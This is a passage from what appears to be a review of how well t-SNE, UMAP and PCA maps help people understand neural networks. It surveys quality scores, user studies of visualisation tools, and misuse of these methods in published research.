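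### Scores for neighbours

Some tools calculate how well a map preserves neighbours instead of leaving the user to check. Suppose 6 of a point's 10 true neighbours, meaning its nearest points in the original data, are among its 10 nearest dots on the map. Precision is the share of nearby dots that are true neighbours, and recall is the share of true neighbours that are nearby. Both are 60% here because there are 10 nearby dots and 10 true neighbours. If the user looked at the 20 nearest dots and found 8 of the true neighbours, precision would be 40% and recall 80%. Some tools use the Jaccard score instead, which divides the number of points that appear in both groups by the number that appear in either. In the first example, 6 points are in both groups and each group has 4 others, so the score is 6/14, or 0.43.

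None of these scores measures how bad the errors are. One of the four false neighbours might be the point's true 11th-nearest neighbour or its 900th. Trustworthiness accounts for this by giving each false neighbour a penalty of r − k, where r is its true rank and k is the length of the list. It then divides the total penalty by the largest possible total, k(2n − 3k − 1)/2 for n points, and subtracts the result from 1. With 1,000 points and lists of 10, the largest possible total is 9,845.

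| The 10 nearest dots | True neighbours among them | Trustworthiness for this point |
|---|---|---|
| Four false neighbours, truly ranked 11 to 14 | 60% | 0.999 |
| Four false neighbours, truly ranked 509 to 512 | 60% | 0.80 |
| Dots placed at random | 1% on average | About 0.50 |

Continuity likewise penalises the missing neighbours, according to how far each one has fallen down the list of nearest dots. A map's score on each measure is usually the average over all its points.

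A reader could easily misjudge these numbers. A score of 0.999 looks almost perfect, although four of the ten neighbours are wrong, and a random map scores 0.5. *Why Can't I See My Clusters* criticises such measures because their values are hard to interpret for a single map and depend on k, and nobody knows whether k should match the perplexity.

The paper proposes its own versions of precision and recall, which compare class labels with the neighbour links that t-SNE or UMAP calculates before it places any dots. If a point has links with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last leads to another class, its precision is 0.8. Recall measures how well the point is linked to the rest of its class. The looser version of recall reaches 1 when chains of links within the class connect the point to every other member.

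The new measures can show which step of the method caused a fault. In one UMAP map of nerve fibres in the brain, a class appeared in two pieces with another class between them. Its recall was very high, so the links had held the class together and the split must have happened when the dots were placed. A second run with the same settings kept the class whole. The silhouette score also showed that the first map was worse, but not why. But the new measures need labels, so they can't help someone looking for groups that nobody has named.

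### Comparing two stages of a dog classifier

In *Parallel Embeddings*, Arendt, Nur and colleagues (2020) tested the Projector against their own tool for comparing models. Their tool shows two maps side by side, groups the dots into clusters, and draws lines between the maps to show which images stay together and which move to another cluster. It also shows sample images and a bar chart of their labels.

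The participants were 24 graduate students in computer science and data science who had passed a short test on machine learning. They examined a network that classified ten breeds of dog. Half compared its activation vectors after 2 and 20 epochs of training, when its accuracy was 76.9% and 80.3%, and the other half compared two of its layers. Everyone used both tools, in random order, and answered the same questions with each:

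- **Accuracy.** Which two or three breeds does the network most often get wrong, which breeds does it confuse them with, and which does it most often get right?
- **Comparison.** For which breeds did classification improve or get worse between the two maps?

Arendt and colleagues marked the answers against the network's results on 1,000 test images. Average precision (the share of named breeds that were correct) and recall (the share of correct breeds that were named) tended to be higher with Parallel Embeddings, but only the difference in recall on the comparison questions was statistically significant. Participants also answered the comparison questions significantly faster with Parallel Embeddings. Those comparing epochs were significantly faster overall, but those comparing layers were not. The results therefore establish an advantage on only one of four accuracy measures, which is weaker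 than the abstract's claim that users were more accurate.

Participants were faster with their second tool, taking an average of 18 minutes 47 seconds compared with 27 minutes 57 seconds for the first, presumably because they already knew the data and the questions. Arendt and colleagues also compared only the times from each participant's first tool and found a similar advantage for their own tool.

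According to the abstract, using Parallel Embeddings first also improved people's analysis with the Projector. The paper supports this by describing their strategies. People who began with Parallel Embeddings tended to look at several clusters before examining one closely, while people who began with the Projector worked through one cluster at a time. Both groups largely kept their habits when they switched tools. The paper does not report whether the first group gave more accurate answers with the Projector, so the experiment shows that habits carry over but not that one habit is better.

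The comparison also put the Projector at a disadvantage because it displays only one set of vectors at a time. Participants had to open it in two browser windows, on two monitors, and look up each dog in both. Smilkov and colleagues had themselves written that comparing two sets of vectors would require substantial additions to the program. Arendt and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show whether their tool is better than others designed for comparison. Participants could have answered all the questions about the two epochs without a map, using a table for each epoch that showed how often the network mistook each breed for another.

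Almost all the participants rated the panel with the search box and neighbour list as the Projector's most helpful part, and it is also the part that depends least on the map.

### Testing t-viSNE on the known mistakes

In *t-viSNE*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020) also used the Projector for comparison, but tested single maps. Their tool runs t-SNE 500 times with different settings, sorts the maps into 25 groups by similarity, and shows one from each group with five quality scores, including trustworthiness and continuity. The user chooses a map and can then inspect parts of the t-SNE calculation that users normally can't see.

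By default, t-viSNE colours each dot by the density of its original neighbourhood, calculated from the point's bandwidth, which an ordinary t-SNE map doesn't show. The size of a dot shows how much of the remaining mismatch C comes from that point, so large dots mark places where the map fits badly. A chart gives the Jaccard score for any group the user selects, at many values of k.

The experiment had 28 participants, mostly researchers, in two groups of 14 with similar education and experience. Each group used only one tool. After watching a video and practising, they examined a t-SNE map of 699 breast tumours, each described by nine measurements. The six tasks corresponded to the six problems with t-SNE that Chatzimparmpas and colleagues took from the Distill article.

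The clearest result came from the question about density. The benign tumours are more alike than the malignant ones, but the t-SNE map can give the opposite impression. Most people using t-viSNE correctly said that the benign cluster was denser, while most people using the Projector said it was sparser. Wattenberg and colleagues had warned about this mistake, and a simple colour scale was enough to prevent it in most of the t-viSNE group.

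Most people in both groups correctly counted two clusters, although four Projector users saw only one. All 14 t-viSNE users named the same measurement as the least important for the clusters' shape, while many Projector users said they did not know. t-viSNE has a chart that ranks the measurements, so the 14 users' agreement shows that they could read the chart. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues accept that they can't be sure the answer is correct. The chart would be less useful for a hidden layer, whose units rarely have names that anyone understands.

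The two groups took similar amounts of time, apart from two tasks that t-viSNE users finished faster. With 14 people in each group, an experiment usually detects only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so smaller differences in speed could have gone unnoticed. The participants also rated their tool on a standard questionnaire, with a maximum score of 7:

| Part of the questionnaire | Projector | t-viSNE |
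|---|---|---|
| Insight | 5.27 | 6.37 |
| Saving time | 5.36 | 6.14 |
| Conveying the essence of the data | 4.74 | 6.27 |
| Confidence | 4.20 | 6.03 |

All four differences are significant at the 1% level. If each t-viSNE user is paired with each Projector user, the Projector user gave the higher average rating in only 7 of the 196 pairs. The largest gap is in confidence, which is desirable only if it is justified. People's answers about density justified it, but t-viSNE does not address one of the six problems, which is that t-SNE can show clusters in random data. No task tested whether the extra displays made participants too confident about these false clusters.

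### Counting insights

In *Embedding Comparator*, Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019) describe a tool that relies less on maps. They first interviewed 13 people who worked with embeddings, several of whom distrusted t-SNE. One had given it up, saying, "You can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE." The tool therefore draws its maps with PCA by default. It calculates the Jaccard score between each word's nearest neighbours in two models and lists the words whose neighbours differ most and least.

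Fifteen people used the Comparator to compare word embeddings trained on English books from 1800–1810 with those trained on books from 1990–2000. They also did the task in a Jupyter notebook, a page for running code, with supplied code for drawing maps and printing neighbours. Seven started with the Comparator and eight with the notebook.

| Average per person | Notebook | Embedding Comparator |
|---|---|---|
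| Time to first insight | 8 min 13 s | 1 min 16 s |
| Insights | 4.1 | 10.7 |
| Theories | 0.3 | 1.7 |

The p-values were 0.003, 0.004 and 0.001. Boggust and colleagues used one-sided tests, which give lower p-values when the result is in the expected direction, but all three values would stay below 0.01 if doubled.

An "insight" was any statement that a word, or a type of word, was represented in a meaningfully similar or different way. A "theory" was a proposed reason for an insight, or a wish to look at the original data or models to understand the insight. Boggust and colleagues counted these statements without checking whether they were true. Some were plainly true, such as that "aids" had changed from meaning "helps" to naming a disease. But the tool opens with a ranked list of changed words, so a user can produce an insight by reading out the first entry. In the notebook, nine participants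 had to think of words that might have changed and look them up one by one.

The participants gave the sorted list much of the credit. One of them tried to program a similar score in the notebook but could not get it to work on more than about 40 words. The experiment is good evidence that calculating neighbour changes for every word saves people a lot of searching. It provides little evidence about whether the maps help, since the notebook could draw them too.

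The test of Emblaze was more realistic but had no comparison. Three researchers each used it for at least two hours on data from their own work. One used UMAP five times to map a network's vectors for 1,500 image patches from mammograms. A patch labelled as a lesion sat among the normal tissue in four of the five maps, and the researcher concluded that the label was probably wrong. That would be a useful discovery, but a doctor would have to confirm it. The researcher also treated groups that looked alike in all five maps as reliable, but Nylund and colleagues' experiments show that repeated runs on the same data can reproduce the same false pattern. *Emblaze* acknowledges that these sessions were not a full evaluation, because the three users had not used similar tools before.

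### Tests by the designers

In all of these tests, the tool's designers also chose the tasks and ran the sessions. Designers naturally choose tasks that their tool supports, though this doesn't make the results wrong. Parallel Embeddings links two maps, and its tasks were about differences between two maps. t-viSNE displays density, and one of its tasks was about density. Better general design could hardly make up for a rival tool's lack of these functions. Participants also used each tool for an hour or two at most, so the results reflect first impressions more than regular use.

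More recent work has not filled the gap. *Embedding Atlas* (2025) presents a program that displays millions of points smoothly and lets users filter them by other information, such as country and score in a map of 196,630 wine reviews. It compares the program's functions with those of other tools and measures its drawing speed, but neither test measures what people learn from the maps. The 2026 study of ChannelExplorer did not compare it with another tool. De Bodt and colleagues call for larger studies in which participants explore the data with a specific goal.

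Such a study could measure understanding directly by asking people to predict how a network will treat inputs they have not seen. One group could use the Projector's map and neighbour list, while another uses only the list. None of the experiments with the Projector made that comparison, so they don't show whether people understand a network better with the map than with the list alone.

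## Experiments on how people read the maps

The experiments with the Embedding Projector compared whole programs, and the map was only one part of each. Other researchers have shown people plain maps and asked what they could see in them, or which map they preferred. Two further studies tested whether people can make sense of other kinds of pictures of a model's workings.

### Twelve methods and four tasks

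Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, tested 60 people on maps made from eight datasets with twelve methods. Most participants were graduate students in computer science. Nineteen had a background in data visualisation, and eleven had done cluster analysis in bioinformatics.

The datasets had between 151 and 1,083 points, 7 to 194 dimensions and 3 to 8 labelled classes. They included handwritten digits, photographs of faces and measurements of olive oils, but no activation vectors from a network. The methods included t-SNE, UMAP, PCA, multidimensional scaling, Isomap and some less well-known ones. Among these were non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the table of data by multiplying two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers, and t-SNLE, a linear version of t-SNE.

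Eight of the methods have a setting for the number of neighbours. For each of these, 20 other students compared maps made with five settings and chose the one that best showed the classes. They knew how many classes there were and how large each was. For t-SNE, they chose perplexities ranging from 5 to 40, depending on the dataset.

In the main experiment, all the dots were grey except those in the question, which were red. Participants answered by drawing a loop around a group of dots:

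- **Clusters.** Select every well-separated cluster.
- **Membership.** Select the cluster that contains the red dot. Xia and colleagues deliberately chose dots near the edge of their class in the original data.
- **Distance.** Select the cluster nearest to the red cluster.
- **Density.** Select the densest cluster.

The right answers came from the class labels and from distances in the original data. Precision was the share of selected dots that belonged to the right class, and recall was the share of that class's dots that the participant selected. Suppose the right class has 50 dots and the map merges them with 70 dots from other classes. A participant who circles the merged group has a precision of 50/120, or 42%, and a recall of 100%. Someone who circles a different, cleanly separated class scores zero on both.

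| Task | Average precision, all methods | Average recall, all methods | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 69% | 67% | UMAP, 89% |
| Membership | 67% | 74% | UMAP, 86% |
| Distance | 32% | 60% | UMAP, 44% |
| Density | 29% | 46% | t-SNLE, 41% |

People were much better at finding clusters than at comparing them. If they had seen every class as a perfect cluster and picked one at random, their precision would have been about 28% for distance and 21% for density, so the averages in the table are not far above guessing. Recall looks better, but maps that merge several classes can raise it, as in the example. Participants told Xia and colleagues that comparing clusters was almost as important in their own work as finding them, with average ratings ranging from 4.03 out of 5 for distance to 4.36 for finding clusters.

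### Do t-SNE and UMAP find clusters while PCA compares them?

Later papers often cite this experiment to show that different methods suit different tasks. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that t-SNE and UMAP are the most effective methods for finding clusters but less effective for comparing densities or distances.

t-SNE came second to UMAP at finding clusters, with precision and recall of about 85%, and both were significantly better than all the other methods. They also had the highest precision on the membership task, where participants needed about four seconds per map.

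For judging density, multidimensional scaling and Isomap had significantly better precision and recall than t-SNE or UMAP, and linear methods had the best results. This is consistent with how t-SNE and UMAP choose a separate bandwidth for each point, which linear methods don't do.

For distance, however, UMAP had the highest precision of all twelve methods, with a statistically significant lead over PCA, but its recall was only 54%. NMF had the best recall, at 75%, and was almost level with UMAP on precision. PCA came third on precision, with 39%, and second on recall, with 74%. t-SNE did poorly, so the usual practice of treating it and UMAP as one kind of map doesn't fit these results.

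Xia and colleagues made twelve predictions and fully confirmed only one, that t-SNE and UMAP would be best at finding clusters. They rejected their predictions that PCA would do best on distance and on density.

The experiment also did not test whether people could find outliers, although Jeon and colleagues cite it when they describe the task of deciding whether a point is a cluster member or an outlier. The closest test was membership, but every red dot in that test belonged to a class that the participant was supposed to find, so a participant who could recognise an outlier had no chance to show it. The experiment therefore gives no reason to doubt the finding of Bergam and colleagues that t-SNE and UMAP tend to hide outliers.

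### Eight questions, asked many times

The comparison of distances is weaker than its 60 participants might make it seem. Xia and colleagues picked one red cluster at random in each dataset, so everyone answered the same eight questions, once for each method. If a map puts the wrong cluster nearest to the red one, nearly everybody who reads it will give the wrong answer. Asking more people shows more precisely how they read that map, but not how often the method makes the mistake.

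UMAP's 44% is roughly what it would score if it put the right cluster nearest in three or four of the eight datasets. It leads PCA by less than five percentage points, and a single dataset is worth 12.5, so choosing a different red cluster in each dataset could easily reverse their order. The density task also had only one right answer per dataset. By contrast, UMAP's lead at finding clusters is much larger, varied little between datasets, and involved all the classes in each one.

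The scores also combine errors in the map with errors in reading it. A participant who correctly identifies the nearest cluster on the map is marked wrong if a different cluster is nearest in the original data. This is a reasonable way to test how useful a map is, but it does not show whether people read maps correctly. Marking each answer separately against the original data and against the positions on the map would have distinguished the two kinds of error.

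The way Xia and colleagues selected the data is a further problem. They kept only datasets whose classes were clearly separate on at least one map, because otherwise the experiment could not have distinguished good methods from bad ones. Every dataset therefore had clusters to find, so a method that invents clusters in random data, as t-SNE can, would not have scored worse for it.

The study also has smaller flaws. All participants did the four tasks in the same order with the same maps, so a cluster shown in red for the distance task could reveal part of the answer to the density task, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. The paper also reports identical test statistics for the membership and distance tasks, 534.79 for precision and 506.43 for recall. At least one pair is probably a copying error, although the differences in the membership task are so large that an error hardly matters for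 that task.

### Which maps people prefer

After the four tasks, participants saw all twelve maps of a dataset side by side and ranked them by how well each seemed to separate the clusters. The best map received 12 points and the worst received 1, so a method that people liked as much as the others would average 6.5.

| Method | Average points |
|---|---|
| UMAP | 9.26 |
| t-SNE | 8.60 |
| Isomap | 6.15 |
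| PCA | 5.86 |
| Multidimensional scaling | 5.16 |
| NMF | 4.53 |

These preference rankings were a reasonable guide to how accurately people had found clusters, with correlations of 0.73 for precision and 0.76 for recall. But the least popular method, NMF, had the best recall on the distance task and almost the best precision, so choosing the most attractive map would have ruled out one of the best methods for comparing distances.

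Xia and colleagues told participants to judge separation, so the ranking doesn't show what people choose by their own criteria. Morariu, Bibal and colleagues (2021) came closer to ordinary practice in *DumbleDR*, where they asked 54 people to pick "good" and "misleading" maps from a line-up without giving them a specific task. The line-ups came from eleven collections of images, with 15 to 20 distinct maps for each. Each map displayed small copies of the images instead of dots, so participants could check whether neighbouring images looked alike.

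An earlier experiment showed people plain dots and told them little about the data. According to Morariu and colleagues, the participants' choices varied widely, though experts agreed with one another more than novices did. When people could see the images, their preferences conflicted in 11% of cases for COIL-100 (a larger relative of COIL-20), 12.5% for MNIST, and 24% for photographs of buildings in Oxford, which most participants rated as hard to judge. People therefore agree more when the pictures have an obvious order, but they could all prefer the same misleading map.

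*Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*, a user study by Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), gives more direct evidence that looks can outweigh accuracy. It found that "visual interestingness", which includes a map's beauty and how strongly it catches the eye, biased practitioners' choice of maps for analysis. The bias was stronger when colours showed the class labels and when people had less time to look. Readers of papers commonly see maps this way, coloured by class and for a few seconds.

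Tight groups of different colours with white space between them are among the most eye-catching things a scatterplot can contain, and Xia's participants ranked the two methods that produce them far above the rest. But visual interestingness is broader than separation, so the result doesn't prove that people choose maps for the gaps between groups.

### How choosing a map adds to the exaggeration

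A preference for separated clusters can mislead users because, as Bergam and colleagues proved, t-SNE can produce widely separated clusters from points that are almost equally far apart. A user who tries several settings and keeps the clearest map exaggerates the separation further.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that maps of one dataset, made with different settings and random starts, have silhouette scores that are normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If a user makes ten independent maps and keeps the best-scoring one, its score will be about 0.38 on average. With 100 maps, it will be about 0.43. The score rises even though the data are the same, and someone who sees only the final figure cannot tell how many maps the user rejected.

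Choosing the clearest map can be reasonable. Some settings produce poor maps, and a user who knows from other evidence that the data has eight classes can sensibly prefer a map that shows eight. Xia and colleagues prepared their maps this way. The choice becomes a problem when the user then treats the clusters on the chosen map as the evidence that the classes exist. A user can avoid this by choosing the settings on one half of the data and mapping the other half with the same settings, or by choosing the map with a score calculated from each point's neighbours in the original data instead of by eye.

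### Recognising a direction in AlexNet

None of these experiments tested what people had learned about a neural network. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, did use a real network, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They compared dividing a layer into single units, which they call neurons, with dividing it into principal components.

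For each unit or component, Dey and colleagues made a strip of pictures showing what the layer encodes at successive points along that direction. They showed 22 participants each strip in its correct order and in a shuffled order, and asked which version changed coherently from left to right. A participant who saw no pattern would be right half the time.

In every layer, participants did better on average with components than with single units. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. This agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found in a small language model, where one unit could respond to several unrelated kinds of text.

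Describing most of the layer's activity also takes far fewer components than units. In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units, the top 42 components hold 80% of the variance, whereas reaching 80% with single units takes the 2,782 that vary most. When Dey and colleagues removed components or units one after another, starting with those of highest variance, the network's accuracy fell faster with components in most layers. Part of this difference is to be expected, because removing the top 42 components takes out far more of the layer's activity than removing 42 units. Removing equal amounts of variance would be a fairer test of which directions the network depends on.

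The participants' task, telling an ordered strip from a shuffled one, was a sensible minimum test, since anyone who can't do it has certainly not understood the strip. But a participant could easily recognise a strip that runs from dark pictures to bright ones and still not know what the network does with brightness. Asking people to place a new photograph on the strip would be harder to pass by noticing a superficial trend. Asking how the network's answer would change if the photograph moved along the strip would test understanding of the network itself.

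The result has some bearing on maps because the axes of a PCA map are two such components. A viewer of a PCA map may well be able to work out what changes from left to right, unlike a viewer of a t-SNE map. But it took 42 components to account for 80% of the variance, so the two axes of a flat map would describe only part of the layer, even if both were readable.

### Data scientists and plots they could not explain

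In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how people use pictures to judge a model. Participants worked with two popular tools that show how much each input contributes to a prediction. These tools do not produce t-SNE maps, and the models used tabular data, so the results are about visual explanations in general.

The first tool fits a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate score for each input:

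score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

Because each f depends on only one input, the tool can draw it as a curve. The second tool, SHAP, explains a model that is not built this way. It divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. For example, suppose a model predicts a 20% chance of a high income when given no information about a person, 30% when given only their age, 40% when given only their education, and 60% when given both. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so SHAP gives it the average, 15. Education adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it gets 25. The two credits add up to the full rise of 40 points.

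Kaur and colleagues first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of the tools. The model used data from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built in several faults that data scientists meet in their daily work. For instance, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made the predicted income jump at exactly 38.

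Only 4 of the 11 noticed anything odd about the jump. Three noticed that two inputs both recorded education, and one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used.

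Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and tools. Each type of plot showed a score on one axis, and participants had to describe what the score meant. The researchers called a description superficial if it only repeated the axis label.

| Description of the score axis | Plot for one prediction | Plot for one input | Plot for the whole model |
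|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Superficial | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

All the participants had access to a tutorial. Many still thought that the scores were the model's predictions or the correct labels.

People can read a plot without being able to define its axes. For example, they can tell from a longer bar that an input matters more. The survey also tested this kind of reading with multiple-choice questions. People answered these more accurately with the additive model than with SHAP, which shows that the design of the picture affects how well people read it. Their confidence in their own understanding correlated at 0.49 with their accuracy on these questions, so it was partly justified.

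### A control with false plots

Kaur and colleagues showed manipulated plots to about half of the survey participants. They had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared as the most important, and vice versa. If people were using the plots to check the model, the manipulated plots should have lowered their opinion of both the plots and the model.

Participants who saw the false plots were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable, no more likely to voice suspicion, and no less likely to think the model was ready for use. Across all conditions, only 18.3% considered the model unready and 14.2% were neutral. Many of the rest relied on their general experience or made up a plausible story to fit the plot.

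More experienced people read the plots more accurately and were less willing to use the model. The paper calls the link between experience and lower confidence in the explanations strong, but the correlation of −0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation. The survey also does not show what people would do with a model they were responsible for, because participants could not explore the data themselves and their answers had no consequences.

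The false plots are the most useful part of the design for testing maps. None of the experiments with the Embedding Projector had a comparable control, so part of the rise in confidence among t-viSNE's users, for example, could have come from having more charts. A researcher could give one group a correct map of a hidden layer and another group the same map with the dots exchanged at random within each class. The clusters and colours would look identical, but each dot's neighbours within its cluster would be wrong. If the second group became just as confident, that confidence would not depend on the details of the map.

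It is unclear whether people would trust a false t-SNE map more or less than a false SHAP plot. A t-SNE map has no labelled axes to misunderstand, but without them the reader also has fewer warnings. Its most misleading features, such as gaps and cluster sizes, seem to need no explanation.

### Predicting what a network will do

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people given a t-SNE or UMAP map of a network's activation vectors predict its answers better, find more of its errors, or trust it more appropriately than people given the same information without the map. Doh and colleagues measured preference, and Dey and colleagues measured recognition. The closest existing test used feature visualisations rather than maps, and measured whether they help people judge what causes a unit to respond.

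Experiments need to measure people's predictions and trust separately, because a map could improve one and damage the other. Suppose people without a map predict a network's answers correctly 60% of the time and say they are 60% sure. With the map, they are right 65% of the time but say they are 80% sure. Their predictions have improved, but their trust is less well calibrated, because their confidence now exceeds their accuracy.

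An experiment would need about 1,500 predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant rise from 60% to 65%. At 30 predictions per participant, that would be 50 people per group, or more if some people were much better at the task than others.

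## How researchers use these maps in published work

Unlike the participants in the map-reading experiments, researchers who publish a map choose the method and settings themselves and decide what the picture is evidence for. Jeon and colleagues studied these choices in visual analytics, the field that builds interactive pictures for exploring data. They expected researchers in this field to know the methods unusually well, so they suspect that mistakes are even more common in other fields.

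### Seven uses of a map

Jeon and colleagues searched the main visualisation journals and conferences for papers published since 2008, the year t-SNE was published. They found 312 and kept the 136 that presented a visual analytics approach or system and used an existing method to draw a map. Two coders recorded which methods each paper used, what people were meant to do with the map, and the reason given for choosing those methods.

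The coders first worked separately, and their agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If they would have agreed on half the decisions by chance, a kappa of 0.62 means they agreed on 81%. They settled their disagreements in three rounds of discussion. Several papers never stated what their map was for, so the coders inferred it from examples. If an example showed a user drawing a loop around a cluster, they recorded the task as finding clusters.

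They ended up with seven tasks, and used earlier benchmarks and user studies to decide which methods suit each one:

| Task | What the reader wants to know | Methods judged suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Which points are most like this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Which points belong to no cluster? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Cluster identification | What groups are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
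| Point distance | How different are these two points? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
| Class separability | How clearly do the labelled classes separate? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
| Cluster distance | How different are these clusters? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
| Cluster density | How much do the members of a cluster vary? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |

The top three tasks mainly require knowing which points are neighbours, while the other four require knowing how far apart points are.

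A map of a hidden layer coloured by class usually serves the fifth task, class separability. By these criteria, Rauber and colleagues should have mapped their digit networks with PCA instead of t-SNE. That advice is doubtful for a layer that separates many classes. A PCA map shows only two directions, so although a gap on it is always real, classes that overlap on it may be separate in the layer. De Bodt and colleagues give an example from the genomes of 3,450 people in 26 populations, where some groups overlapped on the PCA map but separated along the third component.

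The entry for outliers is also doubtful, given Bergam and colleagues' evidence that t-SNE and UMAP tend to hide them.

### What the 136 papers did

t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31, although UMAP has existed only since 2018. PCA and multidimensional scaling each appeared in more than 20. The other 14 methods appeared fewer than five times each.

Jeon and colleagues called a paper correct if all its methods suited the task, a partial misuse if only some did, and a full misuse if none did. Most papers that looked for neighbours, outliers or clusters used a suitable method. Far fewer used one to compare distances, densities or the separation of classes, because many relied on t-SNE or UMAP, which don't suit these tasks. t-SNE had the most misuses, and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse.

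In 44% of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of method. Those who did justify t-SNE or UMAP often called the method faithful to the data, even when they used it to study a property it does not preserve. Many cited the original UMAP paper as evidence that UMAP preserves global structure. One paper argued that t-SNE is stable because its optimisation is non-convex. This is backwards, since non-convexity allows different starting layouts to produce different maps.

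Published warnings did not end the misuse. Wattenberg and colleagues published their tests of t-SNE in 2016, and Google published a similar guide to UMAP in 2019. Jeon and colleagues repeated their analysis using only papers from 2016 onward, then only those from 2019 onward, and found a similar pattern each time. The guides may still have helped their readers, but the review doesn't record who read them.

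### What counts as misuse

Jeon and colleagues interpret the results as showing that researchers correctly choose t-SNE and UMAP for the tasks that suit them. A simpler explanation is that researchers use these methods for every task. If two thirds of the maps for each task were made with t-SNE or UMAP, two thirds of the maps for finding clusters would count as correct, but only one third of the maps for comparing clusters would.

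PCA and multidimensional scaling also count as misused in about half of the papers that use them, which supports this explanation. Jeon and colleagues accept that the problem extends beyond the two methods in their title. People often seem to choose a method without considering what they want to learn from the map.

The review also assesses each map by its method alone, because almost none of the papers reported their settings. This matters little for density, which t-SNE and UMAP even out at ordinary settings, but it matters more for distances between clusters. A t-SNE map that starts from PCA can keep much of the large-scale arrangement, yet the review treats it the same as one with a random start.

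The scoring can penalise good practice. De Bodt and colleagues recommend comparing several methods, but looking for clusters on a t-SNE map and a PCA map side by side would count as a partial misuse.

A more serious limit is that the review counts unsuitable methods, not false conclusions. In many visual analytics systems the map is only an overview. Users select a group of dots and examine it in other charts, where they may discover that the map was misleading. One expert told Jeon and colleagues that false findings were "undoubtedly occurring". Researchers could count them by checking the papers' claims about distance and density against the original vectors.

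### Why researchers choose t-SNE and UMAP

To find out why people choose these methods, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners, from an undergraduate to a professor. Six worked in visual analytics and six in other fields, including chemistry, bioinformatics and computer vision.

Eight of the twelve had adjusted the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated groups. Four adjusted settings without understanding their effects. Four knew of no methods other than t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of those four could hardly tell the three methods apart.

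Advice also influenced participants' choices. Five said that colleagues had recommended t-SNE or UMAP, and one said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification." Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise a less familiar method. In an earlier version of the paper, from October 2025, Jeon and colleagues also report that one participant considered UMAP safe because it was the state of the art.

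Researchers' fear of reviewers suggests that ignorance is not the only cause. A researcher who knows that UMAP distorts distances may still use it if reviewers accept it without question but ask for a defence of any other method. All the papers surveyed had passed peer review at major visualisation venues.

Jeon and colleagues call the hand-tuning "cherry-picking". The term is fair if someone tries many settings, publishes the prettiest map and doesn't mention the others. But trying several settings is also a normal part of exploring data. De Bodt and colleagues compare it to focusing a microscope, and ask researchers to report the range they tried.

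The interviews are more useful for identifying reasons than for estimating how common they are. Even if the 12 participants had been a random sample, eight out of twelve would be compatible with anything from about 35% to 90% of all practitioners. The sample was not random, since the six participants from other fields came through a university's web community and personal referrals.

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight experts on dimensionality reduction, all of whom agreed that the misuse persists. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the researchers recruited people who had written papers on the misuse and showed them the review's findings before asking why it persisted. Their explanations are more informative. Five blamed the availability of software, since t-SNE and UMAP have well-made programs and people who want to try something else struggle to find one that works. Two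 suggested that people are naturally drawn to well-separated clusters, which agrees with the experiments on preference.

### PCA in the natural sciences and business

Researchers in other fields have different habits. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, closely read 71 papers that contained such maps. Twenty were from biology, 20 from chemistry, 17 from business and 14 from physics. PCA was by far the most common method.

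Their citation counts seem to contradict this, but probably understate the use of PCA, because it has no single standard paper to cite, as t-SNE does. They searched for papers that cited the original publication of any of 78 methods, and found 21,249 outside computer science, mathematics and engineering. The three most cited methods were t-SNE, PCA and UMAP. t-SNE ranked among the top three in more fields than PCA did, and UMAP did so only in biology and medicine. The 71 papers are better evidence of what researchers plot, although the sample is small.

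The type of data explains part of the difference. Among papers that reported vector length, vectors averaged 12 numbers in physics, 19 in business, 751 in chemistry and 2,186 in biology. With 12 measurements, two principal components can capture much of the variance, and a reader can see which measurements contribute to each axis. A hidden layer with hundreds of units is more like the biological data, so PCA's popularity in physics is no reason to expect it to work well for networks.

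PCA also suits what these researchers wanted to do. In 46 of the 71 papers they compared clusters, and in 34 they gave a meaning to the axes or regions of the map. Only five papers discussed outliers. Cashman and colleagues still found frequent mistakes. Some researchers used PCA to find clusters, although t-SNE and UMAP are better for that, and others interpreted the distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve them. Some ran statistical tests on the map's coordinates instead of the original data.

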